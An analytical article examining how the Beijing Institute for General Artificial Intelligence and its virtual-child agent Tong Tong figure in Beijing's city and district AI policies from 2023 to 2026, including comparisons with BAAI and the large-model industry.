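# The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in Beijing's AI policy

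## What BIGAI is and how Beijing backs AI research

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 北京通用人工智能研究院) is a non-profit research institute. Its stated goal is a general intelligent agent, a machine that perceives, reasons, sets its own tasks and acts on them. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher, returned to China in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States to found the institute, which he still directs. The Beijing city government backed it from the start. In May 2023 the city also issued 21 measures to promote general AI (the 2023 Measures). The institute and the policy both use the term "general AI", but BIGAI's place in the policy is less clear than the shared term suggests.

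The city of Beijing's support for BIGAI is well documented, but the city was never its only backer, and BIGAI names different backers to different audiences. Its Chinese brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General AI"), lists guidance from the city's Party committee and government, support from the municipal Science and Technology Commission, and further help from the national ministries of science and of education. Its exhibitor's entry for the World Robot Conference, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, lists only the city and the science ministry as government supporters. The *About Us* page on its English website introduces the institute by its affiliation with Peking University and Tsinghua University. The analyst Johnson (2025) also names the city and the science ministry in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, and calls BIGAI a "flagship hub".

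The institute occupies the Future Technology Building in Haidian, the same district as both universities. The building used to be Silicon Valley Computer City, one of the earliest electronics markets in the Zhongguancun technology quarter, where many people bought parts for their first computer.

In a "Spotlight" study of BIGAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted some 30 leading scientists with degrees from American and British research universities, and reported that BIGAI had chosen not to pursue very large language models. In its *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, CSET wrote that the premises had room for 1,000 staff and that BIGAI was the only Chinese laboratory that openly made artificial general intelligence (AGI) its sole mission. CSET also found that BIGAI's operations were merged with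 those of the two universities' AI centres. This makes credit hard to assign, since Zhu also holds senior posts at Peking University.

The study's most quoted detail is probably Zhu's comparison of the project with "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War nuclear, missile and space programmes. Zhu made the comparison himself, to state bodies, so it is good evidence of his ambition but weak evidence of how the state ranks the institute.

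### The new-type research institution

Most Chinese universities and research institutes are public institutions (事业单位), which government departments create and lead. State laboratories have long struggled to turn research into products. The new-type research institution (新型研发机构) is a response to this problem, and provinces tried it before the central government wrote general rules for it. *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* describes Guangdong as a front runner.

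The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology set the general rules in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). Each institution is an independent legal entity. Its board chooses the director and reviews plans, budgets and pay, and the director runs the research. Unlike a traditional state institute, it is free to choose its own topics, recruit openly at market salaries, and move people and equipment between teams. Its income may come from its funders, contracts, technology transfer, government purchases and research grants. Local governments may pay for buildings, equipment, staff housing and running costs.

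Unlike a company, which exists to earn a return for its owners, a new-type institution may take a non-profit form that pays its funders no dividends and puts any surplus mainly into operations and research. The state can still influence it, because it must have a Party organisation and whoever establishes it can dissolve it.

The ministry allows "new-type" institutions to register as private non-enterprise units, public institutions or enterprises. BIGAI calls itself non-profit, which fits either of the first two, but its brochure does not include its registration type. The registration matters a little because a government department leads a public institution directly, while a private non-enterprise unit has at least formal distance from government. The "new-type" label therefore does not show how much day-to-day control the city has.

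BIGAI is one of ten "new-type R&D institutions" in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). Their fields include AI, quantum technology and brain science, and the oldest of them is the National Institute of Biological Sciences. The city offers them stable long-term support and wide freedom to choose research directions and use funds, and it evaluates them against milestones over long cycles.

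BIGAI's brochure places the institute between universities and industry. University professors and their students do the exploratory research, BIGAI builds their results into whole systems and platforms, and joint laboratories with companies bring those into industry. BIGAI is a non-profit, but it also takes part in business. In November 2026 the chip developer 通芯智能 announced seed and angel funding of several hundred million yuan. 王 (2026), in *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构*, reported that Zhu had initiated the company and that BIGAI was among the investors.

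### The city bodies and BAAI

The municipal Science and Technology Commission, which deals with research and supported BIGAI's creation, is the body closest to the institute. Beijing's overarching project in this field is to become an international centre of science and technology innovation. The consultation draft of the regulation for this project, 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京国际科技创新中心建设条例*, gives the city's science department the lead.

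The Bureau of Economy and Information Technology is the city's industry department and deals with companies and sectors. According to Liu Chao Lab, it also supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a new-type institution. The city's AI institutes therefore do not all answer to the same office, and the office behind a policy is a clue to whom the policy serves.

The Haidian district government makes its own AI policy, much of it through Zhongguancun Science City, the district's science and technology zone. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the district had 1,300 AI companies in spring 2024, more than 90 of which were developing large models, the data-intensive systems behind chatbots.

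In November 2018 the Commission and Haidian launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), which the Beijing Municipal Government describes as a home for scientists working on the most fundamental problems of AI. BAAI became an early builder of large models, and at its June 2024 conference the heads of four large-model companies, Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest, discussed the path to AGI together (The Wire China, 2025). In 2020 the city backed a second AI institute, BIGAI, whose founder disagreed with the large-model approach that BAAI became known for.

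### "Small data, big task"

Large models learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text and images. Under BIGAI's slogan, "small data, big task", an agent should instead learn from little data and still handle an open-ended range of tasks, because it has its own goals and some grasp of cause and effect. In a *Science* feature that the institute reproduces as BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own* (2025), Zhu illustrates the difference by comparing a parrot, which can imitate many words, with a crow, which can achieve goals in the real world without instruction.

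The theory has three parts, which Zhu labels C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, the fixed structure that organises information and decisions. U covers what the agent knows of the physical and social world and what it can do there, such as seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V is a value function, a measure of what matters to the agent, and it is supposed to drive U. For example, an agent that cared about a clean floor would notice a spill, work out that a cloth removes it and fetch one without being asked. The values include ordinary wants as well as moral norms, and BIGAI means to draw the norms partly from Chinese philosophy. Zhu calls the project "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心). His team's demonstration is Tong Tong, a virtual child.

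Zhu restated the case against large models in July 2026, when he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time since 2019. The web portal 网易 (NetEase) carried the speech as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). He described the AI boom as a story that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington tell together, and that draws the world's capital into American infrastructure. He wants China to choose its own questions and technical route.

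Zhu made the technical argument more clearly in an interview with Tencent Technology that week (晓静, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*). He said large models are useful tools for conversation, content and code, but that being useful does not make them general. He rejects the idea that more data, parameters and computing power are sufficient for AGI. He compares that approach to a student who gets piles of exam papers in advance and never builds up the knowledge or habits of thought the exams are meant to test. In his view, a model's architecture limits what it can achieve, however much it is trained. He also warned that buying chips and building computing centres can waste resources where there is no effective use for them. That warning is awkward for the Beijing city government, his own patron, because Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, found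 that the city's 2023 documents put particular emphasis on getting more computing power to large-model teams.

Part of the dispute is about how to define AGI. Zhu requires that it handle unlimited tasks, generate tasks for itself and act from internal values. A system that did everything people asked of it superbly would still fail his test if it only followed instructions. The rest of the dispute is about what scaling can achieve, an empirical question on which the industry disagrees with Zhu. 晓静 reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep investing in large models and see plenty of room for improvement, while leading Chinese companies generally hold that large models are the most efficient tool available, even if they are not the end point. 晓静 counts the fall in technology shares in mid-2026 partly in Zhu's favour, but share prices are relevant to his claim of a bubble and hardly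 at all to whether large models can become general. BIGAI's alternative also remains to be proven, since Tong Tong had yet to find a working business model.

Hannas and colleagues collected the views of leading Chinese researchers and found that many share Zhu's doubt that large models will reach general AI by themselves. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thinks scaling still has a long way to go but also wants to learn from the brain. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder, would combine large models with brain-inspired and embodied systems. Zhu goes further than either of them and considers large models a dead end. A government that listened to all three would have reason to fund several approaches at once.

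### What "general AI" means in a policy

BIGAI's Chinese name and the title of the 2023 Measures both use the term 通用人工智能. Heide points out that translators render it, depending on context, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), general artificial intelligence or general-purpose artificial intelligence. AGI normally means a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, while general-purpose AI can mean any system with many uses, such as a chatbot.

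The choice of translation changes the meaning of one line in the Measures: 系统构建大模型等通用人工智能技术体系. Hannas and colleagues translate its core as "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". If 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose AI", the city is promising to develop a range of versatile technologies, with large models as the leading example, and nothing in the line concerns human-like intelligence. If it means "artificial general intelligence", the line places large models among the technologies of AGI, a classification Zhu rejects. Both readings include large models in the category, but they differ on whether BIGAI's goal belongs there too.

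The wider policy context does not settle whether 通用人工智能 means AGI, which is BIGAI's goal, or general-purpose AI such as large models. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. The state-run *Economic Daily* explained the term, in Heide's translation, as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy sounds like BIGAI's goal, but the other three could also describe a large model. Official English does not resolve the ambiguity either. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) uses "general-purpose" for a BIGAI creation that Zhu's team built as a prototype of AGI. The translation "general AI" keeps the ambiguity of the Chinese. A general AI policy may cover either meaning or both, and a reader has to work out which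 from the tasks it sets and the organisations it names.

### Three kinds of evidence

Policy documents are the strongest evidence of what the city and the district committed to do and which office was responsible. They can show whether officials named BIGAI or included its research directions in a plan, but not whether funding followed. Officials may also have had other institutes in mind when they wrote a direction that resembles BIGAI's work.

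Statements by city officials show which achievements the leadership wants to display, and when. But praise commits an official to little, and calling BIGAI a success does not mean ranking it above BAAI or a large-model company.

The record of laboratories, appointments, joint programmes and awards comes closest to showing what BIGAI received and what work it does for the city. Much of this information reaches the public through BIGAI, which has an interest in presenting it favourably. Two national ministries and two universities are also involved, so a new laboratory is not necessarily the result of city support.

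## What the city and district policy documents say

### The Politburo and the partnership plan

In a single sentence of an April 2023 meeting readout, the Politburo called for attention to general AI, an environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. Heide points out that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and that the State Council's 2017 national AI plan and later documents rarely mentioned general systems. The Politburo did not choose a technical route or name an institution, so lower levels of government made both choices.

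In May 2023, Beijing's industry department and two other agencies announced a partnership plan for the general AI industry, with 39 initial partners in five groups: computing power, data, large models, applications and investment. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*, the plan aimed for more than ten commercial applications of large language models a year and a group of leading companies. Baidu, Alibaba and the security firm 360, which had all just launched models, joined as large-model partners. Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center were to pool and subsidise computing power, and Heide interprets the documents as giving the city's large-model teams priority access to this computing power. The data group began with nine members, including the Beijing Big Data Centre.

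Heide and the newspaper don't name BIGAI as a partner, but they name only a handful of the 39, and others could join later by invitation or application. Membership might not have meant much to BIGAI, because "general AI" in this plan effectively means large models. The partners supply what a large-model company needs, and the city measures success by commercial use.

### The 2023–2025 Plan

The city announced the 2023–2025 Plan and the 2023 Measures together on 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). It had released a draft of the Plan for comment in April, the same month as the Politburo meeting, so some of the work probably began before that meeting.

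That draft, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, is much fuller than the official English versions of the final Plan. It openly acknowledges the city's weaknesses, including too little original research, dependence on others for some core technologies, a shortage of top talent and scattered commercial use. Its targets for 2025 were a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan, five to ten new "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) and the appearance of an "embryonic form" of general AI. The draft does not define this last target, and the same passage calls for complete sets of technology for language, vision and multimodal large models, so a chatbot company and BIGAI could each have claimed to meet it.

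BIGAI's line of work comes up in the first of the Plan's 16 tasks, on basic theory. In the draft, the city commits to keep supporting new-type research institutions, and others, in organised research on general intelligent agents (通用智能体) and scientific computing. The final text, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), keeps this commitment and still lists general intelligent agents as a field for new-type institutions. A second official translation by the municipal government keeps the sense that the support is continuing.

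This is the closest the 2023 documents come to naming BIGAI, and the drafters very likely had it in mind. In its World Robot Conference entry, the institute describes itself in nearly the same words, as a new-type institution whose mission is to create general intelligent agents. The Beijing Municipal Government counts only ten such institutions in the city, and not all of them work on AI. The draft also appeared on the website of the Science and Technology Commission, which had supported BIGAI's creation.

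The draft still does not name BIGAI, and its wording lets any other institute or company take up the same research. It mentions BAAI, but only in the name of the "BAAI Scholars" (智源学者), a talent programme that the city meant to continue.

### The 21 measures

The Measures carry out the Plan. The city consulted on a draft for about a week in May 2023. Jiang described the draft in *China’s capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms* as a policy for seizing opportunities in large language models and AGI, with state-funded computing for companies. The 21 measures fall into five groups in the Beijing Municipal Government's official English version.

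Measures 1 to 3 are about computing power. The city commits to buying commercial capacity through the partnership plan, building two public computing centres and managing capacity from different clouds on one platform. The Chinese documents describe the need for computing power as "urgent", according to Heide, who links the shortage to American export controls on advanced chips.

Measures 4 to 6 provide for lawful basic datasets, large collections of Chinese text for training, data-labelling bases and a platform where specialists can label data for a reward. According to Jiang, officials had admitted in the draft that good Chinese-language training material was scarce.

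The third group, measures 7 to 11, deals with models. Four of the five are about large models: algorithms and efficient training (7), training data and tools for managing it (8), evaluation (9), and the underlying software and chips (10).

Measures 12 to 17 cover applications in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, driving and city management, and measures 18 to 21 cover supervision. The English version uses "AGI" throughout, even for customer support in banks, where "general-purpose AI" would fit better.

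Measure 11 is the one that concerns BIGAI. The city promises work on the basic theory of general AI and on new routes towards it, and names three: general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a body such as a robot) and brain-inspired intelligence. The first is BIGAI's goal, which the city presents as an alternative to explore alongside the main programme.

The other measures can still help BIGAI, which needs computers and test sites. But an institute with the slogan "small data, big task" has less to gain than a large-model company from bulk text and mass labelling. The number of measures is only a rough guide to priorities, since the English version gives no sum of money for any of the 21.

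Analysts interpret this mix differently. Heide noticed the support for alternative paradigms but concluded that Chinese policy was shifting towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that China has a broader vision than the West of how to reach AGI, most recently in a nationwide move towards embodied systems. Heide's reading fits most of Beijing's 2023 text better, though one measure, Measure 11, is evidence for the broader vision.

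### Evaluation, alignment and ethics

Most of the safety provisions concern large models too. Under measure 9, the city supports benchmarks and open platforms for testing them. Heide found in the Chinese text that the city wanted independent, non-profit third parties to devise the tests, which would keep developers from evaluating their own models. Models able to sway public opinion on a large scale must pass a security assessment by regulators. Under measure 19, officials are to stay in regular contact with developers and guide them through the assessments and the filing of their algorithms. The remaining provisions cover data protection, research ethics training and review, and trials of lighter supervision in parts of Zhongguancun.

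Heide also found support for "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people intend. Some companies building the leading models treat this as central to safety research. It differs from BIGAI's project, in which an agent acts on its own values, although both are meant to make a machine's behaviour acceptable to people.

The Plan has a wider safety agenda. Its third task covers robust, explainable, fair and secure AI, and includes a graded system for evaluating trustworthiness. Under its sixteenth task, experts check the results of ethics reviews for high-risk research.

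The official English version of the Measures omits intent alignment and does not name BIGAI. But it is a condensed text, and something missing from it may well be in the Chinese. The English versions of the Plan also omit the 300 billion yuan target, which Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) reported from the Plan on the day of its release. BIGAI's absence from the English Measures is therefore only weak evidence that the Chinese text does not name it.

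### Haidian's measures

In 2023 the government of Haidian, BIGAI's home district, issued measures to speed up innovation in large models in Zhongguancun Science City (*关于加快中关村科学城人工智能大模型创新发展的若干措施*), according to the news site Huanqiu. The Beijing Municipal Government's *ZGC Inno-tech Calls for Submission of Projects All over Globe for Competition* (2023) summarized them that May. They cover shared computing, research on AI chips and model building, evaluation tools, and trials of Chinese-controlled models in finance, medicine and city management. The district also wanted to bring in philosophers, ethicists and sociologists to study the safety and social governance of AI. The city's summary includes nothing equivalent to measure 11.

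In February 2025 the district consulted on a draft successor, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*. Its ten articles aim to make Zhongguancun Science City a leading centre of the AI industry. It is unclear whether the district adopted the draft, so the sums below are proposals. Six of the articles set a yearly funding ceiling.

| Purpose | Yearly ceiling (million yuan) | Main limit on each award |
|---|---|---|
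| Research on new technical routes | 300 | 30 million yuan per project |
| Computing subsidies for large-model companies | 300 | Half the bill for Chinese-made computing, up to 20 million yuan a year |
| Rewards for supplying data | 50 | 30% of the sale, up to 3 million yuan |
| Shared technical platforms | 100 | 30 million yuan |
| Applications in industry | 100 | 10 million yuan |
| Vouchers for using Chinese models | 100 | Half the cost, up to 5 million yuan a year |

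The ceilings add up to 950 million yuan a year. BIGAI's best chance of funding is in the first row, which covers new basic architectures for large models, brain-inspired intelligence and other new routes. The row does not mention general intelligent agents, but "other new routes" could include them. Unlike the computing subsidies, this money is not reserved for companies. The fund would cover ten projects a year at 30 million yuan each. Most of the remaining 650 million yuan would help companies build large models or help customers use them. The platform money could also pay for centres that evaluate models or work on safety and ethics.

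### The plans of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 three city departments issued an action plan to spread AI through the economy, citing the 2023 Plan and Measures as its basis. The city wanted to seize the opportunity of AI "based on large models", according to CSET's translation, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). By the end of 2025 it wanted three to five advanced foundation models under Chinese control, 100 excellent industry models and 1,000 successful uses. The city would pay part of the cost of a major project, up to 50 million yuan, and choose the teams by open competition among model companies, software companies and industrial users.

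Two ideas from measure 11 reappear in this plan in changed form. Embodied intelligence comes under robotics, the first of five flagship fields, with the industry department in charge. "Intelligent agents" are tools for schools, hospitals and laboratories. These agents usually contain a large model and carry out tasks people give them, whereas Zhu's general intelligent agent is supposed to find its own tasks.

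The technology news site ijiwei reported that the Science and Technology Commission and other departments then issued a separate plan for embodied AI on 28 February 2025, with targets for 2027 of at least 100 key technologies, 50 core companies and more than 10,000 robots in production. Officials said at the launch that the city had set up a 15-year government investment fund of 100 billion yuan for AI, robotics and other future industries.

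The consultation text of this plan, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, is closer to BIGAI's thinking than anything else the city published after 2023. It opens by describing embodied AI as an important technical route to general AI. For robots in homes and elderly care, it calls for theory and methods for human-machine value alignment and for research into robots that discover and plan tasks by themselves, which are two of BIGAI's main themes. However, the robot's "brain" was to be a large model built on a multimodal foundation model. The city had therefore adopted some of Zhu's aims for an agent while keeping a method he considers a dead end. The text does not name BIGAI, although it lists BAAI's annual conference among the events that should attract foreign partners.

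### Targets, results and the 2026 plans

Wang (2026), citing the city's Development and Reform Commission, put the expected size of Beijing's core AI industry in 2025 at 450 billion yuan, 50% above the Plan's target of 300 billion. This estimate depends on what officials count as "core". It also reflects the whole market, so it can show that the city met its industrial goal but not that any part of measure 11 worked. Wang also lists successes including the Doubao chatbot (172 million monthly users), China's first listed large-model company and the embodied AI company with the largest single round of funding.

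On 5 January 2026 the city announced a new action plan with nine lines of work. It aims to expand the core industry from 450 billion yuan to more than one trillion in about two years. That requires growth of nearly 50 percent a year, compared with "more than 10 percent" in the 2023 Plan. The city also wants a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips and at least 20 new unicorns. Embodied AI and AI for scientific research each have their own line of work. General intelligent agents could fall under the line for original technology but have no line of their own.

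General intelligent agents appear again in the city's July 2026 plan for a modern industrial system, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*. Officials there call for world-leading foundation models, leading industry models and "high-performance general intelligent agents" (高性能通用智能体). This is BIGAI's term, but the city may mean something else by it. In the next sentence, the city aims for more than 90 percent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2030, which sounds like a market for assistants built on large models.

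Two further plans from September 2026 do not contain the term. The digital economy plan, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, puts better language and multimodal models first, followed by new model architectures, swarm intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence as directions to explore. The city also backs several routes to world models, which simulate how physical surroundings change, and promises to improve the 2023 partnership plan. It goes further on safety than in 2023, with a laboratory for attacking and defending AI systems, an emergency mechanism for model failures and a right for the public to appeal against algorithmic decisions. The plan for high-end industries, *北京市“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划*, has much the same order of priorities and includes a promise to strengthen new-type research institutions as a group.

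None of these three plans names BIGAI. City plans of this kind name few organisations, though the digital economy plan does name the Beijing 6G Laboratory and the Beijing Data Group.

Between 2023 and late 2026, BIGAI's approach gained policy support where it overlaps with robotics. Embodied intelligence went from a few words in measure 11 to a three-year plan with production targets and a claim on a very large fund. The policy documents added almost nothing about the more distinctive part of the approach, an agent that learns from little data and acts on its own values. The city never withdrew its support for general intelligent agents, but it did not develop the idea either, and by 2026 a large-model company could use the same term for its own product.

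## How city officials present BIGAI

### Tong Tong in the mayor's report

City leaders' strongest public endorsement of BIGAI's work is one clause in a long speech, the mayor's government work report. The mayor delivers this report to the Beijing Municipal People's Congress every January, covering the past year's results and the coming year's tasks. On 14 January 2025, Mayor Yin Yong listed among the results the official release of Tong Tong, BIGAI's virtual child, calling it 全球首个通用人工智能体, "the world's first general AI agent" (Yin, 2025, *Report on the Work of the Government*).

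The city's foreign affairs office translated the phrase as "virtual figure based on artificial general intelligence technology", which is a weaker claim than the Chinese. Yin had credited BIGAI with building a general AI agent, which is the institute's purpose. The translation describes Tong Tong only as a character that uses AGI technology, though it still implies that such technology exists. This difference is poor evidence that officials doubted Yin's claim, because the translators may just have wanted a phrase that foreign readers could picture.

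Yin presented Tong Tong as a research result rather than as part of the AI industry, whose size he covered elsewhere, under manufacturing. In the Chinese text, the part of the sentence that names Tong Tong begins with the city's action plans for basic research and core technologies. Next come ChainMaker, a blockchain platform with a growing role in national strategies, and a brain-machine interface that filled a gap in Chinese technology. Tong Tong follows, and then the 105 large models that Beijing had registered, more than any other place in China. Yin did not indicate that Tong Tong's maker considers large models a dead end. He did not name BIGAI, but he did not name the developers of the other items either.

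A work report has room for few individual inventions, so the mention of Tong Tong shows that the city's leaders thought it worth publicizing. The mention came with no funding or new task for BIGAI, and Yin did not give technical grounds for the phrase "world's first".

BIGAI's 2026 brochure gives two dates for the mention. Zhu's biography places it in the 2024 work report, while the pages on Tong Tong place it in the 2025 one. The 2025 date is correct. Yin's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2024) reviewed the city's technology results for 2023 without mentioning Tong Tong or BIGAI. Yin delivered it on 21 January 2024, a week before BIGAI unveiled Tong Tong at an exhibition on 28 and 29 January, according to The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024). The biography probably gives the year the report reviews instead of the year it was delivered.

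Two general statements in the 2024 report cover BIGAI. Yin said that the city had supported new-type research institutions in "organised research" and had issued more than 30 support policies for niche sectors such as general AI and humanoid robots.

### What Tong Tong is

Tong Tong is a computer-generated girl who acts in a simulated environment. Xinhua's *China embraces AI boom, diverse application scenarios* (2024) describes a child who looks three or four years old, with a pink hairpin and pink shorts. In the video that BIGAI showed visitors, the developers had given Tong Tong a preference for tidiness, and it fetched a towel to mop up milk spilled on a table. South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* describes another scene, in which it straightens a picture frame and looks for a stool if the frame is too high to reach.

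Nobody told Tong Tong to clean the table, so the demonstration illustrates Zhu's idea of an agent that finds its own tasks. But the developers chose the preference for tidiness behind the task, and spilled milk is an obvious way to test it. The scene is little evidence of how Tong Tong would cope with a situation the developers had not foreseen.

BIGAI says the system combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic, and that it learns more efficiently, is more autonomous and has more explainable behaviour than data-driven large models. The institute also claims that Tong Tong has reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. In May 2024, the Beijing Municipal Government repeated an earlier version of this claim on its English website, which gave the age as three to four.

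Both figures come from TongTest, BIGAI's own rating system, which draws on developmental tests for infants and young children. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, adds a separate scale for values, and sorts agents into five levels. BIGAI built the agent, the simulated world and the test. This is a reasonable way to compare successive versions of Tong Tong, but it is poor evidence that Tong Tong matches a child. A short developmental test is informative about five-year-olds because those who pass can also do many things it leaves out. An agent whose makers designed the test may not have those untested abilities.

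Yin called Tong Tong the "world's first" general AI agent but did not repeat the age claim. Whether Tong Tong is the first depends on what counts as a general AI agent, and BIGAI wrote the definition that Tong Tong meets.

### The 2026 report

In the following year's *Report on the Work of the Government*, delivered on 25 January, Yin (2026) no longer mentioned Tong Tong, and he did not mention BIGAI or use the term "general AI". The AI results he listed for 2025 were testing bases for applications in healthcare, manufacturing and science, the city's continued lead in registered large models, and the new Beijing Data Group. Under future industries, he cited a humanoid robot marathon and the World Humanoid Robot Games. Most of his AI tasks for 2026 concerned applications, such as the use of large models in government services.

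The omission was not necessarily a demotion, since the report covers a single year's results and BIGAI had released Tong Tong in 2024. BAAI is also absent, despite its higher profile. However, of the three items listed alongside Tong Tong in 2025, only ChainMaker also disappeared. Yin reported new advances in brain-computer interfaces, promised new research platforms in that field, and again celebrated the number of large models. City leaders had apparently treated Tong Tong as a one-off achievement, and brain-computer interfaces and large models as continuing programmes to report on each year.

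### The Zhongguancun Forum

BIGAI has also featured at the Zhongguancun Forum, the city's annual science and technology event. In 2024 the forum selected Tong Tong as one of its ten major scientific and technological achievements. Yuan (2024) reports in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event* that the forum held its first AI Day that April, and presents Tong Tong among the achievements released there. Tong Tong appeared in the mayor's report nine months later.

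The second selection, on 29 March 2026, was Tongnao (通脑, roughly "general brain"), a control system meant to let robots interpret a scene, remember it, decide what to do and coordinate their movements. BIGAI is the only source for this selection, and it also says that the national evening news and Beijing's television station covered Tongnao. The choice fits the city's growing interest in embodied AI, and a robot controller is much closer to a product than a virtual child.

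Selection for the forum is a useful favour, but its purpose is publicity. In his 2026 report, Yin grouped the forum with the trade fairs and conferences that the city uses to attract foreign projects. Such events need striking exhibits, and Tong Tong is one because visitors can understand a little girl mopping up milk in a few seconds. The city's investment website uses Tong Tong in a similar way. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2025) lists the "world's first general artificial being", almost certainly Tong Tong, among Beijing's firsts, alongside a large model and an optical chip.

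BIGAI did not dominate the 2026 forum either. The main session of that year's AI day was about open-source AI, and the project announced there was FlagOS 2.0, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026). FlagOS is BAAI's software for running AI models on different makes of chip.

### How the city tells BAAI's story

Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, opened BAAI's annual conference on 6 June 2025, where the programme included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. The Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) reports that he promised stronger and longer-term support for AI talent and said he wanted Beijing to become a global centre for open-source sharing. Comparable visits to BIGAI by city or Haidian leaders, or speeches naming it, are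 not easy to find, though there may have been some. The difference may be partly because BAAI runs a large international conference that a mayor would want to open.

The city's newspapers also give BAAI a bigger part than BIGAI in the city's AI history. In July 2026, *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, traced Beijing's many leading open-source models to October 2020, when BAAI brought together more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to build very large models. City officials saw the potential and approved extra special funds for BAAI to buy computing power. Eight months later BAAI released Wudao 2.0, which had over a trillion parameters and was then the largest model in the world. Several BAAI researchers went on to found or lead companies including Zhipu and Moonshot. Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, called the funding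 decision invaluable.

The article does not identify the officials or give the sum, and Huang has an interest in praising a decision that benefited his institute. But unlike the story about Tong Tong, this one is about city officials who made a choice, paid for it and got an industry in return.

Zhu returned to Beijing to found BIGAI a month before BAAI's project began, so the city was backing both approaches that autumn. Beijing Daily does not mention BIGAI and discusses AGI as the ambition of large-model companies. It reports that Zhipu has a two-year plan to pursue AGI and that Moonshot wants to become the world's leading AGI company.

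BAAI has meanwhile moved from language models to world models. In *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型* (2026), Luo Yidan of the Beijing News calls it the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese large models, after the military school that trained many of China's commanders in the 1920s. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, told Luo that BAAI had finished exploring language models two years earlier and left them to companies. He expects world models to outperform hand-built simulators, given enough data. BAAI is therefore now pursuing a goal that BIGAI also claims, machines that understand the physical world, but with the data-intensive methods that Zhu rejects. The head of one of BAAI's research centres described the aim as AGI beyond human intelligence.

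BIGAI fares better in accounts of the city's AI institutes as a group. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) names BAAI and BIGAI as two of four new AI research institutions and describes the city as committed to diversified technology roadmaps. That commitment is probably the clearest official explanation of why Beijing supports an institute that disagrees with most of the city's AI industry. However, the document's example of a world-leading result is BAAI's multimodal model Emu.

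A year later, Lei Jia and Zhang Yuemeng of Beijing Youth Daily reported in *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026) that people in the industry call the same four institutions the "four guardian warriors" (四大金刚) of the city's basic AI research. They also attribute a speciality to each.

| Institution | Speciality | Result that Lei and Zhang cite |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Frontier basic research, underlying technology and open source | FlagOS software |
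| BIGAI | Theory and construction of AGI, general intelligent agents, training of talent | Tong Tong 3.0, with advances in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence |
| AI for Science Institute (北京科学智能研究院) | AI for scientific research | DPA models of atoms, used in materials science |
| Zhongguancun Institute of AI (中关村人工智能研究院) | Turning research into products, and AI that writes software | Automatic transfer of programs to Chinese-made platforms |

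The city manages all four under the same "five new" rules, which cover operations, public funding, performance reviews, intellectual property and fixed assets. These shared rules place BIGAI in a small, privileged group but do not rank it against the other three. Lei and Zhang write several paragraphs about BAAI's conference and world models but mention only BIGAI's speciality and one result.

### Is BIGAI a "flagship"?

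Johnson, a senior fellow at the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, applies the word to BIGAI only in a photo caption. Johnson's article is about national strategy, and its argument does not depend on the word.

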